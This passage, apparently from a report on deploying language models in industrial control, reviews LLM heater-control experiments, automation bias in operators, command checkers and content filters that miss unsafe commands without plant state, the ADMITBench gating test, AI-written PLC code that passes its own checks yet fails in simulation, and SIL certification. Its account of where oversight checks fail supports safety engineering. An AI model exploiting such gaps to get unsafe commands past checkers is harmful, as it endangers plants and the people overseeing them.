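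A clamp supplies the missing limit on δ. If it keeps the model's setpoint between 40% and 70%, and the right setpoint is also in that range, the model can't be wrong by more than 30 points. But in this example, a 20-point error was enough to cause the trip. To make the limit useful, engineers would have to narrow the range until any value in it was tolerable in any weather, which would leave the model much less to contribute.

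### Experiments with a language model in the loop

Vyas and Mercangöz let language models control real equipment, though only a pair of small electric heaters. A fan blew on one heater throughout to imitate a fault. The model had to hold the average temperature at a target by choosing each heater's power. Other agents checked each proposal and sent it back if it would move the temperature the wrong way or break a power limit. Vyas and Mercangöz compared this system with ordinary PID control. Their laboratory at Imperial College London has funding from ABB, a large automation supplier.

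The paper's abstract describes the performance as "similar" to PID control. Its own results are less favourable, as the time-weighted average errors show (lower is better):

| Controller | Physical heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2.12 |

GPT-3.5's error was about 35% larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and about three times as large in simulation. The gap was larger in simulation mainly because the PID controller did much better there than on the real heaters.

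Response time matters for the supervisor design. With the physical heaters, an answer took 34 seconds on average and 73 seconds at worst. While the agents evaluated a proposal, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures no longer matched the ones the agents were using. This mismatch led to more rejected proposals and longer delays. In simulation, the average was 12 seconds, and the simulated heaters paused while the model planned. The pause made the trials repeatable but removed the effect this delay would have in a real plant.

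Some of the models' errors were plain physics mistakes, such as ignoring heat loss or giving both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. In one comparison, a predicted temperature was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

The same paper also tested recovery planning, which is closer to what a supervisor would do. The researchers drew random maps of up to 25 plant states and asked each model for a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found one within five corrections, while the small Llama model found one only 30% of the time on the largest maps. The test shows that the stronger models can follow a map, but it doesn't show that a plant needs them for this task, because a textbook search algorithm would find the shortest route every time.

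In a second experiment, also from 2025, a language model had a much easier task and the result was cleaner. A Llama model on a desktop computer controlled a simulated oven with a target of 150°C. Its instructions, in plain English, were to turn the heater on below 140°C, off above 160°C, and otherwise leave it alone. The researchers set the model's sampling temperature to zero and allowed it to answer only 0 or 1. After repeated invalid answers, ordinary code would take over.

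The baseline was the same rule written as conventional code. In the main run, the model and the code made the same decisions throughout, each switching the heater 20 times. With noise added to the sensor readings, the model switched it 21 times. The count rose to 58 when the researchers removed the instruction to leave the heater alone between the two thresholds, so changing the prompt had much the same effect as tuning a controller.

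This shows that a tightly restricted model can carry out a simple rule reliably on a slow process. It is a poor argument for using one, because the rule fits in a few lines of code that already existed as the fallback. The researchers suggest that a model would let operators change the rule in ordinary language. Using the model for engineering instead would offer the same benefit if it translated the new wording into code once and an engineer tested the code.

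Both temperature experiments tested direct control, whereas the researchers' main design is supervisory, which Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant resembles more closely. None of the three tests can show how a model would perform in a large plant over several years. The oven was simulated with one equation, and its sensor never stuck as the gauge at Buncefield did. On two small heaters, a bad decision shifts the temperature by a few degrees, and there is no neighbouring process to upset. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge most of these limits and suggest that language models start in non-critical advisory roles before being given closed-loop authority.

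Newer models would probably change some of these numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and a current model that can write and run its own calculations should avoid the heat-loss mistakes. Faster answers would also help. If each took half a second, the model could give 15 answers in the small tank's 7.5 seconds instead of one, though a model that reasons for longer to get the physics right may lose some of that speed. A more capable language model also isn't necessarily a better controller, since GPT-4o did worse than the less capable GPT-3.5 on the simulated heaters.

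A better score on the heaters would still leave the main question open. PID control already controls them with little error, so a new model could at most match it or reduce that error slightly. Kephart's case for generative AI rests on situations where several things fail and the ordinary controls are no longer enough. A convincing experiment would compare a model with experienced operators in such a situation, on a plant whose state keeps changing while the model computes its response.

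## Whether human approval, automatic checks and certification are enough

Both sides rely on a safeguard between the AI's output and the plant. Under an advice-only rule, an operator approves each change. In a supervisory design, software usually checks each change, with a certified safety system as a backup.

### Operators who approve wrong advice

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* uses a fictional story to show how human approval can fail. Jim, an operator, decides how much power an electric-vehicle charging station may draw. His AI assistant recommends a limit based on a day-ahead forecast, and he sets it. The forecast is wrong, and the chargers overload the local power line, or feeder, which disconnects and disrupts supply to the area. Jim later works out his part in the disruption from his activity log.

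The assistant only advised, and a person decided, as the suppliers' rule requires. The wrong number came from a conventional machine-learning forecast, not generative AI, and the assistant passed it on. Jim had nothing to compare it with. The story's investigators conclude that software checks and live readings from the grid's control system would have alerted him sooner.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time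 when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

A plant would soon stop using an AI assistant that was wrong 30% of the time. One that was wrong once a month would mislead operators less often, but they would also have less reason to check it.

Pilots' work is closer to control-room work. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots choose alternative airports in simulated emergencies, using one of four versions of a support tool. The researchers argue that a recommendation pushes pilots to reason backwards from the suggested airport instead of forwards from the situation, a habit that earlier work had called error-prone.

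Defenders of human approval can reply that many experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. In the seven studies where experts did tasks close to their real jobs, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for plant operators, although the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

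Training seems to help with some errors more than others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process plant with automatic alarms and fault diagnosis. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training later overlooked fewer faults, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. General AI training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those offered ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free advice.

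Time matters most when a person supervises an AI that is already acting. In *Shadow operator* (2023), an algorithm made deliberate mistakes on a training simulator for an air-separation plant, and two operators had to take over. They did so at least 114 seconds late, partly because a wrong decision takes a while to show in the readings. If a tank's level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, it rises about 4 points during that delay. The small tank that reaches its trip level in 7.5 seconds would have tripped long before the operators took over.

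The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A control-room screen that lets operators accept a setpoint with one button but makes them fill in a form to refuse it would encourage the same behaviour.

Plants can make approval more useful by giving operators information before a recommendation. One version of Zhang and colleagues' tool continuously flagged possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, without recommending an airport. This helped pilots consider factors the system didn't know about. A similar tool for a water tank would show the inflow, the outflow and a second, independent level reading. Without the second reading, an operator looking at the same stuck gauge as the AI will probably approve its mistake.

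### Checking a command against the machine's state

Software can check every command without fatigue, but it needs the right information. "Open inlet valve for filling" is safe when a mixing tank is 50% full but unsafe when it is 96% full. A checker that receives only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases. Guessing doesn't help, because a checker that allows the command with probability q is right with probability q in the safe case and 1 − q in the unsafe one. On average it gets one of the two right, whatever q is.

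*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models at Singapore Management University on 15 pairs of cases, each with one safe case and one unsafe case. A model passed a pair only if it allowed the safe case and denied the unsafe one. Without information about the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the two apart, even when given the safety rules.

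This failure did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. From the text alone, one model allowed every command and another denied every command, and neither got a single pair right. Yet the first scored 34% and the second 66%, because 33 of the 50 cases in the full set were unsafe.

When the researchers added the machine's state, the four models got 0, 4, 11 and 13 of the 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules necessarily got all 15 right, because the same rules defined the correct answers.

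The models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and none was tested on real or simulated equipment. A larger model would probably score better when given the state, but it would face the same limit without it.

Content filters, which screen text for harmful requests, have this limit too. The researchers tested two of them. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them but also flagged 26 of 49 commands that were harmless under normal conditions.

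Ordinary code should make the final check for rules like these. Once a program has the rules and current readings, there is little reason to ask a language model to apply them. But the code still depends on its inputs. The test used clean, complete and current values, whereas a real sensor can stick, and a person can step into a machine's light beam just after the check.

### Judging the whole proposal

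Simple rules also miss bad actions that stay inside the permitted range. When the model in the storm example wrote a setpoint of 65% instead of 45%, the clamp accepted it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test. The AI must submit a structured record of its proposed action, diagnosis and evidence, which a program then checks at five gates. The last column applies the gates to the storm example.

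| Gate | What the program checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant's description | The record names a valve that the tank doesn't have |
| T1 | The evidence is valid, current and consistent | The weather forecast is a day old |
| T2 | The AI has understood the relevant hazard, or hands the decision to someone else | The AI considers only the risk of running low |
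| T3 | The AI has the authority to act, and the procedure allows the action | An AI with advisory authority issues a command |
| T4 | The predicted physical effects are acceptable over a set period | A simulation shows the level reaching 100% |

The program scores and ranks only the records that pass all five gates, so a good diagnosis can't make up for a dangerous action. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid actions, so an AI can pass by declining to change anything when its evidence is poor.

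Whether a setpoint change passes the gates also depends on the AI's level of authority. At the lowest level it may only advise, at the next it may propose limited changes for a person to approve, and at the highest it may operate within a predefined range.

In the storm example, the fourth gate, T3, wouldn't stop a supervisory AI with permission to change setpoints, but T4 could. If the AI misread a correct forecast, a simulation using that forecast would reveal the overflow, but if the forecast itself was wrong, the simulation could also fail to show the overflow.

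ADMITBench is an offline test, and its first release covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues report no scores for any model, so their work doesn't show how often current models would pass. They also warn that a pass isn't a safety certificate or permission to deploy.

### Control code that passes its checks

When engineers use AI to write control code, they can run checks on the code before it reaches a controller. But some common checks reveal little about how a machine will behave when it runs the code. For example, a program might command a gripper to close, wait half a second and then lift. The code is valid and the commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than usual to close, it rises without the part.

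In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulator to find such faults. They asked six language models to write PLC programs for 100 tasks. They checked each program's structure and its input and output signals, then ran it under several conditions, for 473 cases in all. The simulated machine responded to the program's commands and sent sensor readings back.

In 31% to 88% of the cases whose programs passed that check, depending on the model, the program then failed the task or broke a safety rule. For GPT-5.5, this happened in 520 of 1,393 cases (37%) over three rounds of code generation. In 231 of the 520, the program broke a safety rule. It still completed the task in 16 of those, so checking only for task completion would have missed them. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment.

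More elaborate checking didn't reliably help. The researchers adapted four systems that check and revise their own code, and none was consistently better than asking GPT-5.5 directly. Of the 100 programs one system wrote, 94 compiled in a widely used PLC programming tool, but about 40% of the cases that used them still failed or broke a safety rule.

One AI-generated program passed formal checks but still got stuck. It had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor would confirm that the part had arrived. The AI misinterpreted the sensor's signal as meaning that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for the part to arrive before releasing it. The AI-generated checks contained the same mistake, so the program passed them. A person who wrote the checks separately from the task description might have caught the mistake.

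These results support testing AI-written code against a simulated machine, but they don't justify banning its use in engineering. The researchers' own reference programs passed all 473 cases, so the tasks were achievable. The researchers didn't let the models see a failed run and correct the code, although an engineer normally would. But they also haven't validated the simulated machines against physical equipment, so even code with a perfect score would still need the usual on-site tests.

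### What certification requires

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants. Under both, engineers begin with a hazard, such as an overflowing tank, and decide how far to reduce the risk. They then specify a safety function, such as "close the inlet when the level reaches 4.2 metres", and give it a safety integrity level (SIL). Each level sets a ceiling on dangerous failures:

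| SIL | Probability of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, not because it wears out like a valve, so the standards require more than meeting a numerical target. They also cover how engineers specify, write, review, test and change software, and they require an assessment by people with some independence from the project. A language model fits this process badly, because reviewers can't trace its weights to a specification and each new version would need its own assessment.

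The numbers are hard to meet too. Suppose a language model acts as a continuous safety function, makes one call a minute and gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 calls:

60 calls an hour × 0.0001 = 0.006 dangerous errors an hour

That is 600 times the SIL 1 ceiling of 0.00001. To get below the ceiling at the same call rate, the model would have to make fewer than one dangerous error in 6 million calls.

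Proving such a low rate by testing would also take a long time. The 3/n rule for random tests works for hours of operation too, if errors occur independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. For the SIL 1 ceiling, that gives T ≈ 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years. A hundred identical installations could accumulate those hours in about four months, but only if their conditions resembled those of later use and nobody changed the model during the test.

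Standards bodies have started to address AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes ways to use AI in and around safety functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. Its follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in draft in 2025, is intended to add them, though a technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is law. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep records, show suitable accuracy and robustness, and design for human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Suppliers of these utility systems can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025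 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

It is less clear whether the Act's high-risk rules cover a supervisory AI that only chooses setpoints. The Act defines safety components to include any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could include an AI that chooses bad setpoints. Its preamble describes safety components in critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. On that reading, an AI that runs the pumps at a pumping station may not be high-risk, even though one that protects the station is.

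### An uncertified AI behind a certified trip

Supporters of supervisory AI can reply that the AI doesn't need a safety integrity level (SIL) if it isn't the safety function. Ordinary process controllers usually have none. IEC 61511 allows this, but engineers may not assume that such a controller causes dangerous situations less often than once in 100,000 hours. An independent, certified trip system protects against the controller's failures. An AI that changes setpoints could have the same status, provided it can't alter the trip system and that system has its own sensor, logic and valve.

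This deals well with the overflow hazard and avoids having to prove how a language model will behave on every input. But the trip's protection depends partly on how often the plant needs it. Suppose the tank's ordinary controls would push the level to the trip once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 100 times. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years. An AI with 0.006 dangerous errors an hour makes about 53 a year. If one in 100 of those errors pushed the level to the trip, the plant would need the trip about 0.63 times a year in total, and the expected time between overflows would fall to about 160 years. Engineers would have to include those extra demands in the risk calculation, which requires a defensible estimate of the AI's error rate.

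A trip that works can still be expensive, especially at a site such as Yggdrasil, where a mistake during the restart can mean a week of lost production. If the AI causes frequent trips, operators may also be tempted to bypass the safety system, which would remove the protection that justified letting the AI act.

Other damage can happen without any trip. The tank can be too low for firefighting, or constant setpoint changes can wear out a pump while every reading stays within its limits. Engineers can add a minimum tank level and a cap on how often the setpoint may change, but they have to anticipate each kind of damage.
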